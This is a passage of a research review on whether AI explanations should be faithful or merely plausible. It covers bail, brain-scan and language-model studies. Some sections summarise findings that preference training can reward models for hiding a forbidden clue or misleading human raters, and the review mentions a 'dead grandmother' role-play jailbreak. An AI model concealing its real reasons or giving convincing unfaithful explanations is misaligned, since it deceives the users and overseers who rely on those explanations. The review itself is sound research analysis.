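Passing one test is also weak evidence of passing another. Admoni and colleagues estimated the influence of words with two methods, LIME and a gradient-based one. Training on one method's estimates largely failed to improve self-consistency as measured by the other. The two methods picked the same explanation as the best of five only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Sun reports that training a model on one test of its step-by-step reasoning often did not improve its results on other tests.

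Admoni and colleagues argue that their models were not exploiting quirks of the measure, because a second score that they had not trained on also improved, by as much as 92.8%. This is not very reassuring, because the second score compares the same estimates of influence in another way and so would share their errors. The 92.8% gain was also only from about 0.011 to 0.021, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

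The proponents' best answer is that everyone who wants faithful explanations faces this problem. Even someone who ignores plausibility has to use some imperfect test to choose an explanation method. Chan and colleagues add that UNIREX does not depend on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so researchers can replace them when better tests come along. If developers are going to train highlights on human rationales anyway, it is much better to include a faithfulness loss, judging by the doubled faithfulness score.

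They can also point out that UNIREX's faithfulness loss changes the model as well as its explanations. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) show why this matters. They trained image classifiers to recognise clothing in pictures with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually revealed the answer. They trained some classifiers with a penalty on explanations that pointed outside the clothing, and others with extra pictures that showed only the clothing.

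The penalties on explanations raised the share of importance assigned to the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This method worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, and less well when it was a tint over the whole picture. UNIREX's sufficiency loss resembles this more successful method because it trains the model to give the right label from the highlighted words alone.

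But the same experiments show that changing the model does not ensure that its explanations still match it. In one case with the coloured square, combining all the training methods made the classifier more accurate without the shortcut and less reliant on the square. It also made the explanations more plausible, but they scored worse on a test of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had shifted towards the clothing more than the classifier had. Someone looking at them would have overestimated how far the problem had been solved.

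The proponents' answer therefore gives a good reason to prefer UNIREX to training for plausibility alone, but a weaker reason to prefer it to training for faithfulness without plausibility. An imperfect test lets through some false explanations in either case. Without training for plausibility, some of them will look odd and a reader may question them. Training for plausibility favours those that readers are least likely to question.

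A minimum condition would reduce this danger only if the test for it were hard to exploit. Developers could keep one faithfulness test out of training and use it for the final decision, ideally one that works differently from the training tests. For the film reviews, they could replace "Cannes" with the name of an obscure festival and see whether the model's confidence changes. If it does, a highlight that leaves out "Cannes" is missing a word that influenced the model, even if the highlight scored well on the training tests.

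## Convincing explanations of wrong decisions in high-stakes work

Even a perfect test of faithfulness would pass some convincing explanations of wrong answers, because a model can make a mistake for reasons that look good. This matters little when the model sorts film reviews, but a doctor or judge may act on the mistake.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of a hospital choosing between two explanation methods for an AI system that is right 90% of the time. The methods differ only in plausibility. With the more plausible one, doctors accept the AI's answer in ten more cases out of every 200. If right and wrong answers get equally plausible explanations, one of the ten extra answers they accept will be wrong.

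The other nine will be right, so whether the more plausible method helps depends on how many of those ten cases the doctors would have got right by themselves. If it were only seven, the method improves their results on average, even though it leads them to accept more of the AI's errors. The example shows how convincing explanations let errors through, but not that they make decisions worse overall.

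### A bail model that law students approved

A convincing explanation can also lead people to approve a whole system. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this in *How do I fool you?* with a model for bail decisions, in which American judges decide whether a defendant can go free until trial. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants, with 37 facts about each, and recorded who fled or committed a new crime after release.

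Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and should not use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but left out jail time and failures to appear. It was a short list of rules, one of which labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky, and it was right about 83% of the time on new cases. Because people could read the rules, the researchers could check whether students who saw the model itself would reject it.

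They also wrote three explanations of the model. Each was another list of rules that gave nearly the same outputs as the model, but the lists mentioned different facts. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Outputs matching the model's | Would deploy the model |
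|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one or two of them could account for the difference between 70% and 88%. The gap between the explanations that mention race and gender and those that don't is much too large to be explained that way. The gap appeared even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

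An explanation can closely match the model without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race, and the explanation can use those facts instead. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect. Suppose an acceptable fact $x_1$ and a prohibited fact $x_2$ always have the same value. The model labels a defendant risky when $x_2 \ge 0$, but according to the explanation, it does so when $x_1 \ge 0$. The two agree on every real defendant, but the explanation gives the wrong cause. A tester could expose the error by changing $x_2$ alone, which would change the model's answer but not the answer the explanation predicts.

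This is the first hazard, a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and matching outputs was too weak a test to catch it. Asking different questions about the model may work better. Six other students could explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result is close to the 9.1% who trusted the model among students who saw it directly.

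Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary explanation methods do so. But a developer could mislead people without meaning to. If a developer produced all three explanations, saw that they matched the model about equally well, and kept the one that legal experts found most reasonable, it would be the third.

### When a person and an AI beat either alone

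The bail study doesn't measure the accuracy of individual decisions. Jin and colleagues address this with two theorems about complementary performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

In their set-up, the person sees the AI's answer and its explanation, then either accepts the answer or uses their own. Let $m$ be the AI's accuracy, $h$ the person's and $t$ the team's. Let $a_r$ be the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and $a_w$ the share of its wrong answers. If the person is equally accurate on every kind of case, then

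$$t = m\,a_r + h\,[\,m(1-a_r) + (1-m)(1-a_w)\,]$$

The first term counts right answers that the person accepts. The bracket counts all the answers they reject, and they get a fraction $h$ of those cases right by themselves.

The first theorem covers explanations whose plausibility has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. The person then accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate $a$, and the formula shrinks to

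$$t = a\,m + (1-a)\,h$$

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, accepting 90% of the AI's answers gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 79%. More convincing explanations could raise this to 80% at most, when the person accepts every answer. Jin and colleagues point out that the hospital might as well have let the AI decide alone.

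Still, 79% is nine percentage points better than the person managed without help. If the only aim were to beat an unaided person, persuasive but uninformative explanations would succeed whenever the AI was more accurate than the person. Jin and colleagues reply that people then lose their ability to question decisions and gain nothing that the AI couldn't have provided alone.

The second theorem gives the condition for doing better than both. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the team has to beat $m$. Setting $t > m$ and rearranging gives

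$$a_r > \frac{h(1-m)}{m(1-h)}\,a_w + \frac{m-h}{m(1-h)}$$

If the AI is 80% accurate and the person is 70% accurate, the team beats the AI when roughly $a_r > 0.58\,a_w + 0.42$. A person who accepts half of the wrong answers must then accept more than about 71% of the right ones. When the person is at least as accurate as the AI, the team has to beat $h$ instead, and the last term disappears.

If the person accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.846, higher than the person's or the AI's alone. The person accepts wrong answers in 10 of every 100 cases, down from 18.

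The table adds two more invented cases, all with a person who is right 70% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 79.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 85% | 79.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | 84.6% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 93.9% |

In the second row, the explanations help the person tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough for the team to beat the AI. In the last row, the person tells them apart as well as in the third, yet the team is less accurate than the AI alone. In every 100 cases, the person rejects 9.5 right answers to catch 2.5 wrong ones, and often replaces the right ones with mistakes. The more accurate an AI is than the people using it, the better its explanations must help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones for them to improve on its accuracy.

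### People who know when they need help

The theorems assume that whether someone accepts an answer depends only on how plausible its explanation is. But people also know something about their own abilities. Suppose a doctor is always right on the easy half of the cases and right 40% of the time on the rest, which is 70% overall, as before. The AI is right 80% of the time on both halves, and its explanations are equally plausible whether it is right or wrong.

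If the doctor ignores the AI on the easy cases and accepts its answer on the hard ones, the team is right 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time. The doctor then accepts half of the AI's right answers and half of its wrong ones, and the first theorem's formula gives only 75% for those rates. This is too low because the formula assumes the doctor is right on 70% of the cases where they reject the AI, when they are right on all of them.

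So uninformative explanations don't make complementary performance impossible. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they used the simplest possible set-up, and that people may treat an AI's answer as a second opinion instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Their simulations agreed with the theorems but used the same accept-or-reject rule, so they check the algebra and don't provide evidence about how people behave.

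Persuasive explanations would still be risky in this example, because the doctor reaches 90% only by refusing help on the easy cases. If the explanations convinced the doctor to accept the AI's answers on those cases too, the team would fall to 80%.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and three wrong answers

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, an earlier study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues that shares two authors with the critique, tested an AI with doctors. It recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to grade 25 brain scans each as showing either glioblastoma, the most serious grade of a type of brain tumour, or a lower-grade tumour. Six dropped out before finishing.

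For each scan, the doctors first gave their own grade. They could revise it after seeing the AI's grade, and again after seeing a heatmap explaining the AI's grade. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement, which is a measure of plausibility.

The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% after seeing the AI's grade and 88.5% after seeing the heatmap. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The AI was right on 88.0% of the scans, so the study found no complementary performance.

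These ratings averaged 6.45 when the doctor's final grade matched the AI's (649 decisions) and 3.82 when it did not (95). Jin and colleagues, who reanalysed the ratings in their critique, take the gap as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept an AI's answer.

Agreement is a weak sign of acceptance, because with only two possible grades a doctor will often agree with the AI by coincidence. In the original study, doctors had already chosen the AI's grade in 615 of 759 decisions before they saw it. They later changed their grade in at most five of those cases, so at least 610 of the 662 final agreements, or 92%, did not result from the AI or its heatmap.

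Many doctors already agreed with the AI, which could also explain much of the gap in the ratings. Jin and colleagues still found that plausible explanations increased agreement after adjusting for how easy each scan was. But this adjustment doesn't solve the problem, because how easy a scan is isn't the same as whether the doctor already agreed.

The study's counts are more useful for testing the theorems' assumptions. They show what the doctors did after seeing the AI's grade but before seeing any heatmap.

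| Before seeing the AI's grade | Decisions | Changed to the AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 94 | 36 (38%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Both right | 576 | – |
| Both wrong | 39 | – |

When the doctors disagreed with the AI, they were more than twice as likely to defer to it when it was right as when it was wrong. They had no explanation to go on, so they must have used something else, perhaps a sense of which scans they found difficult. They were initially right on 86% of the decisions the AI got right, but on only 56% of those it got wrong. This makes complementary performance harder to achieve than the theorems imply, because doctors who reject a wrong answer are less likely than usual to have a right one to replace it.

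The doctors' final grades could still have been more accurate. Either the doctor or the AI was initially right in 720 of the 759 decisions, but the doctors' final grade was right in only 659.

The heatmaps did little to close this gap. After seeing them, the doctors changed 13 grades, nine correctly and four incorrectly. A warning would have been most valuable in the 47 decisions where the doctor and the AI were both wrong before the heatmaps appeared, but the doctors corrected only three of these. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues note that people who had already given two grades might have been reluctant to change them again, so heatmaps might have more influence if shown earlier.

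In practice, doctors who make the same mistake as the AI might not look at its explanation. Before seeing an explanation, doctors in the study said whether they wanted one, and they were more likely to say yes when they had disagreed with the AI. Five of the 35 never wanted one.

The study provides little direct evidence about misleading explanations, because with 88% accuracy on 25 scans, each doctor who finished saw only three wrong answers. The doctors gave the heatmap for one of these an average rating of 6.65, above the overall average of 6.12. This isn't a clear case of a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, because the researchers question the scan's official grade. The heatmap for another wrong answer got only 4.13. One for a right answer got 3.13, so a doctor who relied on plausibility might have rejected a correct grade.

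### Sixteen ways to explain the same predictions

Jin and colleagues also looked for misleading explanations without using human readers. They trained five neural networks, differing only in their random starting numbers, to grade brain tumours. They then applied 16 heatmap methods to each network's predictions on 74 scans, which gave 370 explanations per method. They measured plausibility as the share of the highlighting that fell inside a human-drawn tumour outline. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility was high, the network gave the correct grade a low probability, and the gap between the two was large enough.

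Methods with higher average plausibility produced misleading explanations more often, and the correlation was strong. This follows partly from the definition of a misleading explanation. All 16 methods that Jin and colleagues used explained the same predictions, so the probability of the correct grade was the same for every method. A method that put more of its highlighting inside the tumour on every scan would inevitably produce more explanations that counted as misleading.

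A method could have avoided this by producing highly plausible heatmaps only when the network was right. The correlation suggests that the most plausible methods generally weren't that selective. But the count leaves out the correct predictions they made more convincing. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone would have accepted more wrong grades, because no doctor saw the heatmaps in it.

Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the 16 methods differed in faithfulness. A method that outlines the tumour regardless of what the network does will look plausible whether the grade is right or wrong. Such unfaithful methods could explain the whole pattern, in which case choosing a faithful method would solve the problem. Among five methods with similarly high faithfulness, the more plausible ones still tended to give more misleading explanations, but five are too few for a statistical test.

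### Why faithful explanations can still mislead

Faithfulness would probably not be enough to stop explanations from making wrong decisions convincing, because an explanation can accurately reflect how a model reached a diagnosis that is wrong for the patient. If a model mistakes a lower-grade tumour for glioblastoma because the scan shows glioblastoma's typical features, a perfectly faithful heatmap could highlight those features and convince a neurosurgeon that the diagnosis is correct.

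Medical evidence only makes a diagnosis more or less likely, and good evidence sometimes supports the wrong one. Some misleading explanations are therefore unavoidable, just as good doctors sometimes make reasonable mistakes. Jin and colleagues call the combination of plausible reasons and a wrong conclusion logically invalid, which would be right if diagnosis worked like a mathematical proof, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Elsewhere, they set the more realistic goal of keeping the number of misleading explanations below a limit.

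Faithful explanations do help when a mistake has an odd cause. If a model grades a tumour based on a stray mark at the edge of the scan, a faithful heatmap will highlight the mark and give the doctor reason to doubt the grade.

A faithful explanation also has to tell doctors enough to judge it. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues chose their heatmap method from 16 because it was the most faithful, but it didn't significantly improve the doctors' accuracy. Doctors complained that it showed where the AI had found something important but not what it was or why it mattered. One doctor couldn't tell whether a highlighted area was supposed to be dead tissue inside the tumour, because the heatmap had left out a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere.

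### Plausibility as a means to something else

Jin and colleagues would still use plausibility to measure how useful an explanation method is for a particular purpose. If doctors will use explanations to check an AI's answers, the score is the correlation between the plausibility of the explanations and the correctness of the answers. Raising the plausibility of every explanation by the same amount would not improve this score.

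Even a modest correlation between plausible explanations and right answers could help. In the earlier example where the team reached 84.6%, that correlation is only 0.42 if the person accepts an answer exactly when its explanation is plausible. Real doctors won't follow plausibility so strictly, though, and Jin and colleagues haven't tested whether methods with higher correlations lead to better diagnoses.

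When an explanation should be plausible depends on its purpose. A developer looking for bias needs explanations that are less plausible when the model relies on something it shouldn't, as the bail model did. A researcher hoping to discover something new about tumours would be most interested in correct predictions with implausible reasons.

A high correlation doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights sensible words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would get an excellent score without describing the model. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every method for faithfulness before using the correlation.

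Doctors who only want to know which answers are likely to be wrong might learn this more directly from a well-calibrated confidence score than from an explanation. Jin and colleagues accept that the two overlap and suggest combining them, so that doctors can see from an implausible explanation both that an answer is doubtful and why. This would be better than a score alone if doctors could use the reason to work out the right answer, but the heatmaps in the neurosurgeon study rarely helped them do that.

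Researchers would also have to measure the correlation again for each new model and task. Jin and colleagues compared the average plausibility of 12 methods on brain tumours and on knee injuries, and found that the two sets of scores were only moderately correlated. So a hospital can't assume explanations that give good warnings about one AI system will do the same for another.

No method will remove every misleading explanation, so Jin and colleagues also want developers to tell users how often misleading explanations occur, as they would with the AI's error rate. They suggest showing the AI's second most likely answer as well, with an explanation for it. A neurosurgeon who saw equally convincing explanations for both grades would at least know not to choose a grade by how convincing its explanation was.

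## Language models that explain their own answers

Until about 2023, researchers who wanted plausible explanations needed people to mark words in thousands of texts or write out their reasons, and then had to train an explanation method on the results. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now writes a fluent reason for almost any answer when a user asks. Researchers call this a self-explanation because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation.

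Suppose a model reads the review "The product was expensive but of high quality and very useful" and predicts that the customer will buy the product. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) describe three ways the model might explain its prediction. It could reason step by step towards the prediction (a "chain of thought"), list the words that mattered, or describe a change to the review that would have reversed it. Most readers would find any of these explanations reasonable.

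Researchers could choose whether earlier explanation methods should aim for plausibility. Language models' explanations of their own answers are plausible even when researchers don't aim for it, so the dispute is now about whether these explanations are also faithful, and whether the training that makes them convincing makes them less accurate.

### Where the plausibility comes from

Agarwal and colleagues trace the plausibility of language models' explanations to two stages of training. A model first learns to continue trillions of words, nearly all written by people, so its explanations resemble the ones people write. Developers then use preference training, which pushes the model towards responses that human raters like. Raters see only the text of an explanation and cannot check it against the model's workings. Agarwal and colleagues therefore consider this stage "effectively equivalent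 to optimizing for plausibility", and suggest that it could conflict with faithfulness.

They did no experiment on this, and their argument shows only that raters don't directly reward faithfulness, not that raters' preferences reduce it. If a model calls a film review positive because of the words "acting" and "superb", a rater will probably like the true explanation. The conflict arises when raters would dislike the true reason.

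Researchers already knew that self-explanations could leave out what drove an answer. In a 2023 experiment that Agarwal and colleagues describe, Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct answer always came first. This steered a model towards wrong answers on other questions, and its explanations changed to support them.

### Experiments on preference training

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested what happens when an honest explanation would displease the rater. They gave a small Llama model algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, but told it not to use the solutions. In a second task, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes about jobs.

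To find out whether the model was using the forbidden clue, the researchers removed it, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or "toolmaker" with "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the clue and the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the clue was present.

The preference training used reward models, which are programs trained to score responses as a human rater would. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and training pushed it towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations for the model's single most likely response and for the majority answer among 16 varied responses.

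| Task | Before training | Trained with the smaller reward model | Trained with the larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, single response | 24.8% | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| Algebra, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| Pronouns, single response | 13.7% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Pronouns, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 9.8% | 25.0% |

Unfaithful explanations became more common in six of the eight comparisons, though some increases were small. On the pronoun task, the result depended on the reward model. Ferreira and colleagues note that reward models differ in how strongly they penalise an admitted violation.

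One reward model's scores explain why the training had this effect. It gave high scores to correct algebra answers that didn't mention the solution, and lower scores to correct answers that mentioned using it. Simply picking the response it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, but reduced the share of responses that mentioned using the solutions from 2.7% to 1.7%.

To fix this, they gave the reward model the missing information. Whenever removing the clue changed the model's answer, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the clue, before the reward model scored it. On the pronoun task with the larger reward model, this cut unfaithful explanations from 20.8% to between 10.7% and 12.3%, which is lower than before any preference training. The method helped less with algebra. It also requires someone to know in advance which clue to remove,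 and nobody will think of every clue a model might use.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found a similar preference without training a model on it. This 2025 paper had GPT-4o score pairs of responses from other models, where one response admitted the influence of a misleading cue and the other did not. GPT-4o preferred the unfaithful response, which left out the admission, 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Some prompts had told the model not to be swayed by the cue, which could explain the lower scores for admissions. But GPT-4o still preferred the unfaithful response 69% to 82% of the time with two kinds of cue that came without that instruction. The researchers used GPT-4o in place of the reward models that companies use, which they could not obtain.

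*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this problem "faithfulness bias". A reward model that is given only the text cannot distinguish real reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards. A separate problem is that preference training can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), this training raised human approval of a model's answers to questions by 6 to 9 percentage points but barely improved their correctness.

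Together these experiments show that preference training can reward a model for hiding its reasons when those reasons would look bad. Because the researchers chose situations in which an honest explanation would reveal such reasons, the results don't show that preference training makes explanations less faithful in general.

### An epilepsy prediction and a pupil's sum

Agarwal and colleagues propose that whether an explanation should be faithful or plausible depends on how it will be used, and they defend this with two imagined cases.

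In the first example, a language model trained on old medical records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, but the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit or the weekday of the appointment. Such details could easily correlate with epilepsy in the records if, for example, a clinic saw most of its epilepsy patients on Tuesdays. A doctor who checks the blood results will find that they match the explanation and may accept the prediction. The doctor would have ignored the prediction if the explanation had mentioned the weekday.

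In the second case, a pupil asks for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, or may calculate it in some way that no person would. A faithful account of this would not help the pupil, who needs to see that

$$5! = 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$$

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that medicine, finance and law require faithful explanations, while education and storytelling benefit more from plausible ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this conclusion.

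They are right about what the pupil needs, but the text the pupil receives explains factorials, not the model, and would be just as true if the model didn't exist. The pupil needs a correct method, explained clearly enough to follow. Faithfulness to the model is therefore the wrong test, and so is plausibility, because a pupil who has never seen a factorial might be equally satisfied with "5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15".

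The case shows that people often ask a model about the world rather than about itself, and that "explanation" can refer to either answer. It therefore doesn't show that a plausible explanation of a model can be better than a faithful one.

This also makes it risky to apply the rule by field. If a school uses a model to mark essays, a pupil who asks why an essay got a low mark is asking about the model's decision. If the model marked it down because of an unusual name at the top of the page, a sensible paragraph about weak structure would mislead the pupil as badly as the blood counts mislead the doctor. But a doctor who asks a model how a drug affects the kidneys may want only correct medical information. The rule therefore works only if "use" means the question someone is asking rather than the industry they work in.

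A self-explanation rarely makes clear whether it describes the case or the model. "Her white blood cell count is high, which suggests a raised risk" could be a claim about the patient, the model, or both. The doctor can check the claim about the patient against her records and a textbook, but checking the claim about the model requires an experiment on the model.

### Reasoning text as working notes

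Many recent language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this improves their accuracy on hard problems. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that such reasoning is not necessarily faithful just because the model used it to reach the answer.

Researchers have compared a language model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board would soon fill with intermediate results but omit most of the thinking, and the person might use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. A language model similarly produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and carries nothing from one step to the next that it couldn't recompute from the text so far. The text is the "state" of the computation, the information needed to continue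 it.

Their mathematical example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

A program can find the number after 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 by multiplying these numbers in pairs and adding the products: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. If the program writes down only the sequence, it has the numbers it needs for the next step, but the sequence doesn't explain how it got 42. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would then write "11, 11, 12, 15, 24" and still get 42, but anyone who took those numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

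This shows that reasoning text can be useful without being faithful. Levy and colleagues go further and claim that the text is not a faithful explanation. They cite experiments in which models left out important influences or ignored details of what they had written, but these experiments show only that the text is sometimes unfaithful. A partial record can also be informative. For example, someone who recognised the Catalan numbers could predict that the next would be 132 without knowing how the program multiplies.

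*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it examined treated chains of thought as a way of interpreting a model. It recommends keeping chains of thought for communication and using separate experiments to check whether they are faithful.

### How well self-explanations predict behaviour

One such check is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Agarwal and colleagues give an example where it would not. GPT-3.5 refused to describe how to make napalm, and listed "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. It complied when the user asked it to play a dead grandmother who used to work in a napalm factory, even though the request still contained the word "napalm". The word may have caused the refusal and the story may then have outweighed it, so Agarwal and colleagues go too far when they infer that the word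 was not really the cause. Either way, the explanation was clearly a poor guide to how the model would treat a similar request.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model would do on a changed input. The researchers had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, make and explain yes-or-no decisions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to resign. They then took a similar case from the same dataset, usually differing in one or two facts, and had five other language models predict the first model's decision, once without the explanation and once with it.

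The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. If it rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Every model's explanations helped, and the best model's corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used the models' reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users, which is evidence against dismissing that text as working notes.

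Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 7% of cases for the leading models and 15% for the smallest. In one example, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Swerving is an active measure, so this respectable-sounding principle can't have determined its choice.

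Unlike that example, most of the misleading explanations don't look like a model hiding a reason people would dislike. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more often misleading after a change in education or occupation, but not after a change in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is reporting on itself, because any sensible explanation of a decision might help to predict similar decisions. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family (a series of related models, such as GPT-5).

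| Family of models being predicted | Score with their own explanations | Score with explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the differences are statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. An outsider has no access to how the model reached its answer and can only offer a good reason for it. So most of the predictive value in this test came from something close to plausibility, presumably because these models mostly decide such cases on sensible grounds.

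This is encouraging for someone predicting a model's ordinary behaviour but much less so for someone looking for the odd case, because plausible reasons predict a model well when its grounds are sensible and fail when they are strange or improper. The scores fit this pattern, averaging 42.8% on predicting diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. The predictors were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would gain as much.

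Mayne and colleagues found some evidence about preference training by applying the same method to successive versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers released copies from each stage of its training. Scores rose over the stages after the initial training on text, which include preference training, although one stage of training on instructions lowered them. The final version of the largest model scored 34.3%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding by McMillan and colleagues that preference training can improve faithfulness in some settings.

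The Olmo models were probably becoming more capable and more consistent at the same time, so the rise can't be credited to preference training itself. But the rise does count against the idea that the usual training makes explanations less faithful overall. The harm that Ferreira and colleagues found may be confined to cases where the model has an incentive to conceal something, which are also the cases where a faithful explanation matters most.

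### Supplying the missing fact

Another way to test a model's stated reason is to fix the problem it mentions and ask again. For example, if a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, someone can add that fact. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with six open models. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions about films and people, and each candidate came with a short profile.

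In one example, a Llama model had to identify which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out a 1921 film "because the profile does not mention the director's death". Rastogi added a sentence to the profile giving a date of death, and the model switched to that film. It kept its original answer when he added an unrelated sentence of similar length instead. The added date was false, but that doesn't matter here, since the model's stated reason was only that the profile didn't give one.

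One part of the largest run used three models and about 380 such items. In 25 of them, the missing fact made the model switch but the unrelated sentence did not, and in 7 the reverse happened. The difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A second set of three models did not reliably show this difference, with counts of 10 and 6, but that test was too small to rule it out.

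Even in the first set, the stated reason made a difference in only a small share of cases. That doesn't prove the other reasons were false, because an option can have several faults and fixing one may not be enough. A simpler check gives stronger evidence against the stated reasons, because in about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile already contained it.

Rastogi's strongest result came from a sentence unrelated to the model's stated reason. The sentence changed the model's choice more often when he added it to the option the model had rejected than when he added it to one it hadn't mentioned (36 items against 9). Models may be easily disturbed by changes to their second choice. This can't explain why two sentences added to the same profile had different effects, but fluency might. The two sentences also differed in fluency, and the effect was weaker and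 no longer significant among the pairs that were most alike. Rastogi concludes that it is "still unknown" whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

If ordinary training doesn't reward faithfulness, developers could add a reward for it. Early attempts had little success. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that extra training and examples of faithful reasoning helped slightly but did not carry over well to other datasets. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results, but with one-word explanations.

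Cheah and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters to mention a factor if and only if it had changed their answer. They asked a question, such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, with the options "to be helpful" and "to take credit". They then inserted a word, as in "Jordan *secretly* stayed late", and asked again. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if the answer changed and leave it out otherwise.

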